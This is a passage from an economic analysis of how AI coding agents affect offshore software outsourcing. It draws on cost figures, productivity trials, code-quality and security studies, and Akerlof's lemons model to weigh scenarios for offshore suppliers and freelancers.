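If buyers are spread evenly by size, offshore firms that adopt AI first grow much bigger than they were before AI. If most buyers are small, offshore firms' sales never recover to half their old level, because the firms lose the cheap jobs to AI and charge less for the rest. Freelancers who build simple websites probably face a market like the second one. A bank replacing its payment system is at the large end of either market.

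The result is also sensitive to AI's quality. In the second row, offshore firms keep a narrow band of buyers between 250 and 350. If AI's quality were 0.63 instead of 0.60, nobody would buy offshore work done without AI. Offshore firms that use AI are safer, and even against home developers who also use it, they keep some buyers until AI alone reaches a quality of about 0.74. All of this assumes that buyers can see how good each option is before they pay, which is often untrue for software.

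### What the tools cost to run

The $5 price for AI alone was invented, but Anthropic has published average costs for companies that use its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic charges them for tokens, the small pieces of text that the underlying model reads and writes. According to *Manage costs effectively*, its guide for customers, the average cost in mid-2025 was $6 per developer per day, or about $50 to $60 a month. A year later Anthropic gave an average of about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 a month, with costs below $30 a day for nine out of ten users.

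Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, attributes the increase in cost to longer sessions and more automated work. Claude Code rereads whole files and the session history at each exchange, so a long session uses far more tokens than several short ones. The monthly bill rose faster than the daily one, which suggests developers also used the tool on more days.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost at $100 to $250 a month for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. Teams of agents working in parallel use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. The paper cites an estimate that the price of running a language model has fallen 600-fold in total, but companies are spending more because they use far more tokens.

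At WWT's labour costs, the average Claude Code bill is 1 to 2% of the cost of an American engineer and 4 to 6% of the cost of an Indian one. A bill of $2,000 a month would be 14% of the American's cost and nearly half of the Indian's. Davison (2026), in *AI coding costs set to outstrip developer salaries*, reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The average monthly bill for Claude Code rose by a factor of about 3.5 in roughly a year. Two more such increases would bring it to a little over $30,000 a year in 2028, which is more than half the cost of WWT's Indian engineer but less than a fifth of the cost of the American. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, but Gartner's forecast looks more plausible for offshore developers than for American ones.

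If developers in both countries use the same tools, the tools add the same amount to both costs. The gap in dollars stays the same, so the threshold in the distance model does not move, but the percentage saving shrinks. A tool that costs $15 an hour raises the home cost from $100 to $115 and the offshore cost from $35 to $50, so the home cost falls from 2.9 times the offshore cost to 2.3 times.

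For a single task, the human cost is often larger than the AI cost. WWT lists Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 to build a medium-sized feature would use $25 worth of tokens, though real tasks vary enormously. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that a person takes 45 to 90 minutes to write the specification for such a feature. That costs $75 to $150 at the home wage of $100 an hour and $26 to $53 at the offshore wage of $35, not counting the time to check the result.

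So "near-zero marginal cost" describes the agent's part of the work better than the whole job. If paying for a person's time raises the price of the AI option in the quality model from $5 to $15, AI alone serves buyers only up to 150, not 250, and the old kind of offshore work keeps those from 150 to 350. That person's wage still depends on where they live, which supports Baldwin's argument. AI suppliers could also raise their prices if few of them can offer the best agents.

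### Whether cheaper software means more software

We can't predict how many programmers the world will employ just from a fall in the labour needed for each program, because people may buy more programs if the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e. A 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5% if e is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if e is 1.5.

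Suppose AI makes developers k times as productive and the price falls in step with the cost, to 1/k of its old level. Buyers then want k to the power e times as much software. Each unit takes 1/k as much labour, so total labour changes by the factor

k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1)

When productivity doubles, the results are as follows.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −50% | −50% | −50% |
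| Software bought | +41% | +100% | +183% |
| Labour needed | −29% | no change | +41% |
| Total spending on software | −29% | no change | +41% |

The price halves in every column, while employment may fall by more than a quarter or rise by two fifths.

Baldwin makes an informal case for a high e. He thinks service work has a long tail of tasks that people never get round to, plus many messy compromises made to meet deadlines, so people would use a productivity gain to do more of this work. Husting's app for horse riders is an example of a lower price creating demand. He used an AI tool to rewrite its ride-tracking feature in a newer framework, and could now consider converting the rest of the app. He would otherwise have run it on the old framework for years, because it doesn't earn much and paying an offshore developer to migrate it would have been hard to justify.

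But Husting met that demand himself with an agent, so it created no work for an offshore developer. Total labour can rise while offshore labour falls. In the column with e = 1.5, total hours rise by 41%. If offshore workers' share of those hours fell from 50% to 35%, they would work slightly fewer hours than before.

The formula also overstates how much demand would grow, because it assumes the price falls by the same percentage as the labour. Labour is only part of the price, about 56% at Infosys. If AI halved that part and the other costs and profit on each project stayed the same, the price would fall by 28% instead of 50%. With e = 1.5, clients would then buy 64% more software, and making it would take 18% less labour than before. To keep everyone employed, e would have to be about 2.1. The other costs would probably fall too in time, so the real result may lie between these two calculations.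 Still, elastic demand (e above 1) is not enough on its own to protect jobs.

Nobody has a well-established value of e for custom software. American software employment grew while programming was moving abroad, but the spread of the internet raised demand at every price in the same years, so one can't calculate an elasticity from that history.

Raymond and Dillon's study provides more recent evidence, though it doesn't estimate e either. They distinguish the labour that AI saves on existing tasks from the labour that firms add when they produce more software, and they measure the net effect along with any change in who does which tasks. Firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical staff within a year, so in the short run the savings outweighed the expansion. A low e would produce this result, but so would a high e if firms took several years to think of new things to build, and the study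 covers only one year after adoption. Raymond and Dillon also suggest that large established companies may be slower to expand than small ones.

### Work that AI does not speed up

AI speeds up coding far more than it speeds up deciding what to build and checking the result, but all three models treat it as if it made the whole job faster or cheaper. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, a developer's blog post, argues that agents need the same detailed specifications and careful code review as an offshore team. A company that was bad at buying software from India may therefore also be bad at getting it from an agent.

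The distance model gives a different result if AI doesn't speed up some of the original 1,000 hours of work. Those hours remain however large k becomes, and offshoring still saves $65 on each. If they make up more than 31% of the original hours, the savings exceed the $20,000 coordination cost, and offshoring still saves money overall however good coding agents get.

That result depends on the remaining work going abroad too. If the client's staff have to write the specifications and check the code wherever the coding happens, offshoring saves nothing on those hours. The original threshold of 3.25 then applies to the coding alone, and it is lower if there are fewer than 1,000 hours of coding to begin with. An offshore supplier's future may thus depend on whether it can take over the specifying and checking. Suppliers with many new graduates and few people who know the client's business are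 badly placed to do that.

Checking may also become the bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper summarised by MIT Sloan (2026), warns that AI could produce output faster than people can verify it, and that companies which automate entry-level work may cut off their supply of future experts. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that each urgent fix for a fault introduced by AI takes two to four hours of a senior engineer's time. When senior engineers' time is scarce, a country with many of them at moderate wages can still sell their work, even if demand for junior coding disappears.

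Some companies go abroad for reasons other than price. Sam Clemens, co-founder of the software company Reprise, told LeadDev that he had hired a team in Ukraine and Poland to build an AI system for his product. The team had already done this kind of work for other clients and learned from its mistakes, whereas his American engineers lacked the expertise. Lower wages may have helped, but a model that treats offshore work as cheaper and slightly worse than local work would have predicted that he would hire locally.

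## If AI tools help developers only a little

If AI makes developers only slightly faster, wages still decide where most software work goes. Take the distance model again, with developers at $100 an hour at home and $35 offshore, and a coordination cost of $20,000 on a 1,000-hour job. The percentage that a client saves by going offshore works out as

65 − 20 × k

where k is how many times faster AI makes developers in both countries. The client saves 45% without AI, and still saves 40% if AI makes everyone a quarter faster.

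People who say that AI helps only a little can mean different things. They may mean that developers write code no faster than before, or that they write it faster but companies don't finish much more software because something other than coding holds them up. They may also mean that everyone gains equally, so developers in rich countries get no special advantage. Equal gains can still be large, and in the distance model, large equal gains hurt offshoring unless AI also cuts the coordination cost.

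### Do developers work faster?

The largest experiments on developers doing their normal jobs date from 2022 and 2023. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials that companies ran to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, then still an autocomplete tool. Each company chose at random which developers got access, or which got it first. The researchers counted the pull requests that developers completed each week. A pull request is a piece of work, such as a new feature, that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main program.

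| Company | Period | Developers | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,746, mostly in the United States | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | Jul to Dec 2023 | 320, in Southeast Asia | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| All three combined | | | +26% | 10 |

These effects apply only to developers who took up Copilot, and 30 to 40% of those studied never tried it. Based on the combined result, the true gain is between about 6% and 46%. The range is wide partly because most developers finish no pull requests in most weeks.

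The Accenture trial is the most relevant to offshoring, because Accenture is a large outsourcing supplier and the participants worked in a cheaper region. On its own it is weak evidence, since its estimated gain of 18% has a standard error of 19 and the true effect could easily be zero. Developers there also built their code (turned it into a program that runs) 92% more often, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, so they may have been accepting suggestions and building the code to see whether it worked. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests, and the researchers saw no sign of worse code. A second Accenture experiment broke down after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from the remaining data is a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

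A later trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite result, with tasks taking 19% longer when developers could use AI. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had each worked for years on a large open-source project. The developers listed 246 tasks from their projects, each expected to take about two hours, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

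The participants in the study by Becker and colleagues knew their programs very well, and those programs averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards for new code. A supplier's new graduate who has just joined a project is in nearly the opposite position. The slowdown therefore does not show that AI is useless to offshore teams, and Becker and colleagues warned against reading it that way. Participants also overestimated the time they had saved by about 40 percentage points, and that finding has held up better than the slowdown.

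METR, the research organisation where Becker and colleagues work, repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. But METR thinks these figures understate the time saved, because the experiment had stopped attracting the people who gain most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and some developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers.

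Newer tools have therefore made the 19% slowdown out of date as a description of AI coding. The Copilot trials are also out of date, since they tested autocomplete and many developers now use agents. No equally well-controlled experiment has replaced them, because it is hard to find developers willing to work without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The estimates differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an optional dashboard. Even the lower figures may be inflated. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between developers' perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains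 of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Why much more code became only a little more software

The difference between speed and value also appears in records of what developers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They identified when each developer first used a given AI tool and compared that person's output with a similarly active developer's output from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier period because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

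The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on a task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
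| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers who wrote 17 times as much code released 30% more software. Autocomplete alone was associated with 228% more lines of code and 10% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Somebody has to decide which features to build, check that the code is right, fit the pieces together and prepare the release. An agent can write a pull request alone, but in the model the pull request is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. If AI multiplies the material arriving at a stage by A and human effort there doesn't change, the output of that stage is multiplied by

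[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the incoming material. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more material can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3.

With an invented value of θ = 0.5, for example, a stage produces 21% more if AI doubles the code arriving at it. Even with unlimited code, it produces only 26% more, because the reviewers can't keep up. Adding a second stage of the same kind reduces that 26% gain to 10%. Better code-writing alone therefore can't raise finished output past a ceiling, though a tool that also does the later human work can.

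Company records also suggest that review is a bottleneck. Faros AI, a vendor that collects activity data from engineering teams, had followed 22,000 developers by May 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

More releases also don't guarantee more users. Demirer and colleagues checked four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

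The GitHub figures may be a poor guide to offshoring because they cover public projects, many of them by occasional contributors, whereas suppliers like TCS mostly build and maintain private systems for companies. Those systems could have tighter bottlenecks, since the client's own staff must explain requirements and accept the result, as the German financial firm's projects showed, or looser ones, since a company, unlike a hobbyist, can assign more reviewers. Counting releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more.

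### Who gains most?

Even a small average gain could help offshore suppliers if their staff gained the most. The best evidence for that comes from customer support, which India and the Philippines also sell to American companies. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers as a software company gradually gave them an AI tool that suggested replies in customer chats. With the tool, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved about 30% more, while the best workers gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

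The tool seems to have taught the newcomers what the best agents already did. When it broke down, people who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. The agents' English also improved, especially that of international agents, and fewer new workers quit. Both would help an offshore supplier, since misunderstandings and staff turnover were among the main costs clients paid on top of the contract price. A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, supports some of these findings. Its support staff identified customers' problems faster and got better ratings with AI, though *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also reports signs that the tool disrupted the work of top performers.

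Programming may not follow the same pattern. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that newer employees completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot and longer-serving employees 13% more, but the difference could be due to chance. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, found the reverse among American developers who contribute to public projects. Those who wrote 29% of their code with AI, the American average at the end of 2024, made an estimated 3.6% more commits. The gain was 6.2% for experienced developers, and the researchers detected none for beginners, although beginners used AI more. Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, told Corvinus University that the gap between beginners and experienced developers "is widening, not closing".

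These results may differ because of who catches the mistakes. A support agent who gives a bad answer usually hears about it from the customer within minutes. A junior programmer may not notice that the AI's code is wrong, and Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to spot it. At Microsoft, colleagues reviewed the juniors' pull requests, so more of them could turn into usable work. If this is right, the gain to an offshore team depends on how many experienced people it has. The usual team of many juniors and few seniors would produce more extra code than the seniors could promptly check.

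Offshore developers also need to use the tools. Daniotti et al. measured AI use by training a program to recognise AI-written code and running it on more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers in six countries. To create training examples, they had one language model describe in English functions (small self-contained pieces of code) that people had written in 2018, and had another write new code from each description.

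| Country | Share of new Python functions written by AI, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| Germany and France | 23 to 24% |
| India | 20% |
| China | 12% |

The figure for China comes from *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the work. Russia also lagged. Wachs attributed the delay in both countries to barriers that their governments or the AI providers had set up. India faced no such barriers and had been catching up fast since 2023.

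American developers' greater use of AI gave them very little extra output compared with Indian developers. If the 3.6% gain scales with use and applies equally in both countries, Indian developers gained about 2.5%, a difference of around one percentage point. By comparison, Indian wages in the distance model are about a third of American wages. But the data are old and cover only public code in one programming language, so they are weak evidence about developers at Infosys or TCS, whose employers choose their tools. A lasting American advantage from access to AI seems unlikely, unless the best agents become too expensive for suppliers who charge $25 or $35 an hour.

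### How likely this is

Whether offshoring survives in the distance model depends on which of these measurements is used for k. The table below keeps the coordination cost at $20,000 and treats extra output per developer as if it were extra speed.

| Measure of AI's effect | k | Saving from offshoring |
|---|---|---|
| Task time, early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues | 0.84 | 48% |
| Task time, returning developers in METR's later trial | 1.22 | 41% |
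| Pull requests, Cui and colleagues | 1.26 | 40% |
| Releases, Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 | 39% |
| Value of work, METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 | 37% to 25% |
| Commits, Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 | 9% |
| Speed, METR's survey | 3 | 5% |

The middle rows are the most relevant to a client that buys a working system, and most of the saving remains in those rows. Coding makes up more of a migration job, so the lower rows may fit it better. Infosys claims it cut the time and cost of the Hertz migration by 60%, which would put k at 2.5 and the saving at 15%.

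Prices would fall even in this scenario. If AI cut a supplier's labour costs by a fifth, and those costs made up 56% of its prices, as they do at Infosys, competition could lower its prices by about 11%. That would hurt a firm with a 20% margin if it couldn't cut its own costs as fast, but it would not end the industry.

The claim that AI doesn't speed up coding is no longer tenable in late 2026. Through early 2026, AI sped up coding much more than it sped up finished software in public projects, and probably at many companies, but this pattern is much less certain to hold in future. The ceiling in Demirer and colleagues' model applies only while people do the reviewing and deciding, and newer agents can complete some tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more. There are also signs of recent acceleration. The research group Epoch AI rated the daily work of 41 contributors to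 OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that the share of days representing at least 12 hours of engineering effort rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't prove that AI was the cause, and people who build a coding agent are not typical developers.

As a rough guess, there is a one in five chance that in 2028 AI will still be increasing the amount of finished software each developer produces by less than half. A gain this small is more likely on old, poorly documented systems, where the client's knowledge and the reviewers' time limit how fast work gets done, and less likely on small new programs that one person can describe and check.

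## If AI floods the market with mediocre software

In the second scenario, AI makes code almost free to produce, but people still need time to judge whether it is good. Unlike in the earlier quality model, buyers can't see how good each option is before they pay, and this changes which suppliers survive.

People who could not program start selling software, and programmers sell more of it. The number of experienced reviewers grows more slowly, so reviewers fall behind or check each piece of work less closely. More faulty software gradually reaches buyers, who often can't read code and see only that the program opens and the buttons respond. Since they can't tell whether work was done carefully, they won't pay extra for careful work. Suppliers who spend money on checking can't recover it, so they stop checking or leave the market.

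Reviewers seem to be checking code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests that used AI as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. On pull requests with no trace of AI, the rate fell to 46% of the early 2024 level, perhaps because some of them used AI too.

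### How careless work can drive out careful work

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained the last part of this process with used cars. Sellers know whether a car is a lemon (a bad car) but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and owners' values are spread evenly from zero upwards. At a price of $1,000, only cars worth less than that to their owners come up for sale. The average one is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, although every sale would have benefited both sides.

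The software market need not go that far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small company wants a stock-control system. A careless supplier has an AI agent write it for $2,000 and barely checks the code. A careful supplier spends the same $2,000 on code, then adds 60 hours of checking and repair at $100 an hour, for a total of $8,000. The careful version is worth $20,000 to the buyer and the careless one $6,000. The buyer can't tell them apart, so pays what an average system is worth.

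| Share of suppliers who are careful | Price | Careful supplier's profit | Careless supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $17,200 | $9,200 | $15,200 |
| 50% | $13,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| 20% | $8,800 | $800 | $6,800 |
| 10% | $7,400 | −$600 | $5,400 |
| None | $6,000 | | $4,000 |

Once fewer than one supplier in seven is careful, the careful ones lose money and leave. Buyers can then get only the system worth $6,000. Sales continue because that system is still worth more than it costs to make, but each sale creates $4,000 of value instead of the $12,000 a careful supplier's system would have created. In practice, suppliers would also undercut one another, which would drive careful ones out sooner because their systems cost $6,000 more to make.

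AI both helps and hurts careful suppliers. If writing the code by hand cost $9,000, a careful system would cost $15,000, and careful suppliers would need to make up at least 64% of the market to survive. When AI makes code cheap, they need only 14%, so they can survive alongside many more careless suppliers. But AI also brings in suppliers who could never have written the system by hand. The net effect depends on how many of them there are and how bad their work is.

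### Is AI-assisted code worse?

Much of the recent evidence comes from static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns without running it. Researchers can scan thousands of projects this way with little effort, but many of the warnings are about untidy code that no user would notice.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. They estimate that these problems then slowed the projects down. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may apply more to small teams than to suppliers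 with formal review.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits from 6,299 projects that carried an explicit trace of an AI tool. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Others did break code. In an Intel project, for example, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the mistake stayed in the code for three weeks. Nearly a quarter of the tracked problems were still in the latest version of the code.

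These figures don't show that people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human-written code with the output of three AI models. In Python, the human code had 429,247 defects, more than the code from two of the models. Nearly half of the human defects came from using parts of a program marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose.

Security looks worse. Veracode, which sells security testing, gives AI models coding tasks and checks the results for vulnerabilities. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate across more than 100 models at 56%, up from 55% in the first report. The average moves slowly because it includes old models, but six of the eleven new models also scored only 50 to 53%, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić,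 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking by late October and describes the progress as slow. These tasks test security directly, so the failure rate in ordinary code could be lower.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications already in public use that were made by "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and accepting the result with little or no reading of the code. It found at least one vulnerability in 91% of these applications and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as critical or high. Many let users reach data or functions that should have been closed to them. Better prompts and better agent software reduced the risk without removing it, and agents often identified a security risk and still produced insecure code. A buyer who tried out one of these applications would probably not have noticed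 the vulnerabilities.

The best controlled experiment on maintenance, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett et al., 2025), found no harm from AI assistance. It had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other participants, who extended it without AI. This second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents, and its participants read what the assistant wrote.

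This evidence doesn't show that AI code is clearly worse than human code, line for line. Security and the amount of new code that nobody reads closely are stronger reasons for worry.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines such a flood at a medium-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes added to the main program) per person within a year. The company put no limit on tool spending. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

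The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but it is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI tools, and removed general trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use to about 1.5 times its level before AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from better AI or from something else.

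The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Splitting up their work would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. But AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This matters to offshore suppliers, who do a lot of maintenance on old systems. Spending on Claude Code also rose in nine months from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the higher figure is about a fifth of the cost of the Indian engineer in WWT's comparison.

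The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, and the company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Approximate share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

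Even so, the share of pull requests that the company later reverted fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Developers patch many faults without reverting the original change, and badly organised code may cause no trouble until somebody has to alter it years later.

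The result also comes from a setting where Akerlof's argument is weakest. This company runs the software it writes, so it suffers from its own mistakes and has a strong reason to notice them. A supplier who hands over a program and moves on has much less reason to care about mistakes, and the buyer has no records like these to consult.

### When everyone can write a good proposal

Freelance platforms are much closer to the used-car market, because clients hire strangers for one-off jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and drew 2.7 million applications. India had the most applicants, and the United States had the most clients. An applicant names a price and writes a short proposal.

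Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, clients could learn something useful from a proposal tailored to their job. Writing one took a little effort, and freelancers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted its job, from 0 to 18. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between proposals, helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by $26.

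In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Its proposals scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and freelancers who spent less time on an application with the tool tended to score higher. The scores stopped predicting who would do the job well, so by 2024 clients valued a better proposal at only $15 and a similar advantage in reputation at $46, up from $28. Applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and the share sent by freelancers who had not yet been hired rose from 13% to 21%.

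Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, clients hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when clients have to rely on price. Average pay falls by 5%. The chance that a job gets filled barely changes, and clients end up about as well off as before because they pay less for worse work. This is much milder than the market collapse Akerlof described, and able workers bear most of the loss.

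Nobody has directly observed those changes in hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied cover letters on the same platform over six months. They too found that clients gave less weight to the letter and more to past work on the platform, but found no change in pay or in how often clients and freelancers reached a deal.

This is bad news for an able programmer in Nagpur or Lahore who has no reviews, even if AI has improved their work. Baldwin expects AI to make cheaper foreign workers better value, but clients have to be able to see the improvement, and the proposal was one of the few places where a newcomer could show it. Reputation is a poor replacement because newcomers can't earn reviews until someone hires them, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics clients can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.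 Newcomers could accept very low prices for a while or offer small paid trials, and Galdin and Silbert suggest that clients do more short-term hiring to find out who is good. Others will probably join an established supplier and give up part of their rate to work under its name.

### Tests, guarantees and reputations

Automated tests address the problem most directly, because they let a buyer see some of the quality before paying. They work best where something already defines the right answer, as the old system does in a migration, and less well for faults nobody thought to test for. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) lists 87 types of problem that developers attribute to AI-generated code, and they go well beyond programs that give wrong results. The list draws on 299 conversations with AI tools, 20 interviews and a manual check of 914 code changes whose descriptions seemed to mention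 fixing AI-generated code.

AI can also write the tests and review the code. If it did so reliably, judging code would become nearly free too, and this scenario's premise would no longer hold. The revert rate stayed flat at the company that doubled its output, which is a small sign in that direction. But Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. Using a different company's model for the review should help, though models that learned from similar code may still miss similar problems.

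Guarantees move the risk to the seller, who knows more about the work. In the stock-control example, suppose that careful and careless systems both sell for $10,000, but 10% of careful ones and 60% of careless ones fail in their first year. A money-back guarantee costs the careful supplier an average of $1,000 a job and the careless one $6,000. The careless supplier still makes more profit, $2,000 a job compared with $1,000. If the guarantee pays $15,000 instead, the careful supplier makes $500 a job and the careless one loses $1,000. To drive out careless work at this price, the guarantee has to pay more than a full refund.

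Outcome-based payment has the same weakness. If the client pays only for a system that works, care is more profitable than carelessness only when the price exceeds

cost of checking ÷ difference in failure rates = $6,000 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = $12,000

Small jobs will often fall below that line. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as failure. When a program meets the document's requirements but doesn't do what the users needed, as happened at the German financial firm, each side will blame the other.

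Akerlof saw brand names as another remedy, because a disappointed customer can stop buying. Clients on Freelancer.com have already begun to rely more on reputation, which favours freelancers who have one. A flood of mediocre code is therefore likely to do the most damage in small jobs between strangers, where guarantees cost too much to enforce and clients don't expect to buy again.

### Could offshore firms sell the checking?

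A client might avoid this problem by running the agent itself. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* argues that this takes the same specifications and review as buying offshore. The essay adds that the client should order work in stages, as experienced buyers of offshore software did, and correct mistakes before they build up. Programmers used to learn what a problem involved while writing the code, and now somebody has to do that thinking separately.

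The comparison between AI agents and offshore teams holds better for review than for specifications. An offshore team that misreads a document may take weeks to deliver the wrong thing. An agent may make the same mistake in an hour for a few dollars, so a client can start with a vague request, look at the result and correct it, which is an advantage for new applications. Someone still has to write down the rules that aren't visible on any screen, such as who may see which customer's records. Reviewing the code takes at least as much care as before. If the system fails, the client has no supplier to call.

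Akerlof pointed out that a merchant who can recognise good cars and guarantee them can earn up to the whole difference between what the buyer would pay and what the seller would accept. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect profits to move from producing work to verifying it and insuring the outcome. The research firm Forrester advises software service providers to stop selling engineering capacity and sell "assurance as a service", which means taking long-term responsibility for security, maintainability and cost.

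Large offshore firms have two advantages here. The first is lower wages, which still matter because checking takes labour. The 60 hours of checking in the stock-control example cost $6,000 at home but $2,100 offshore at $35 an hour, before any coordination cost. The second is that big firms can spread the risk of guarantees. A freelancer could be ruined by a $15,000 payout on one job, while a firm that sells a thousand such jobs can expect about a hundred failures and add $1,500 to the price of each job to cover them.

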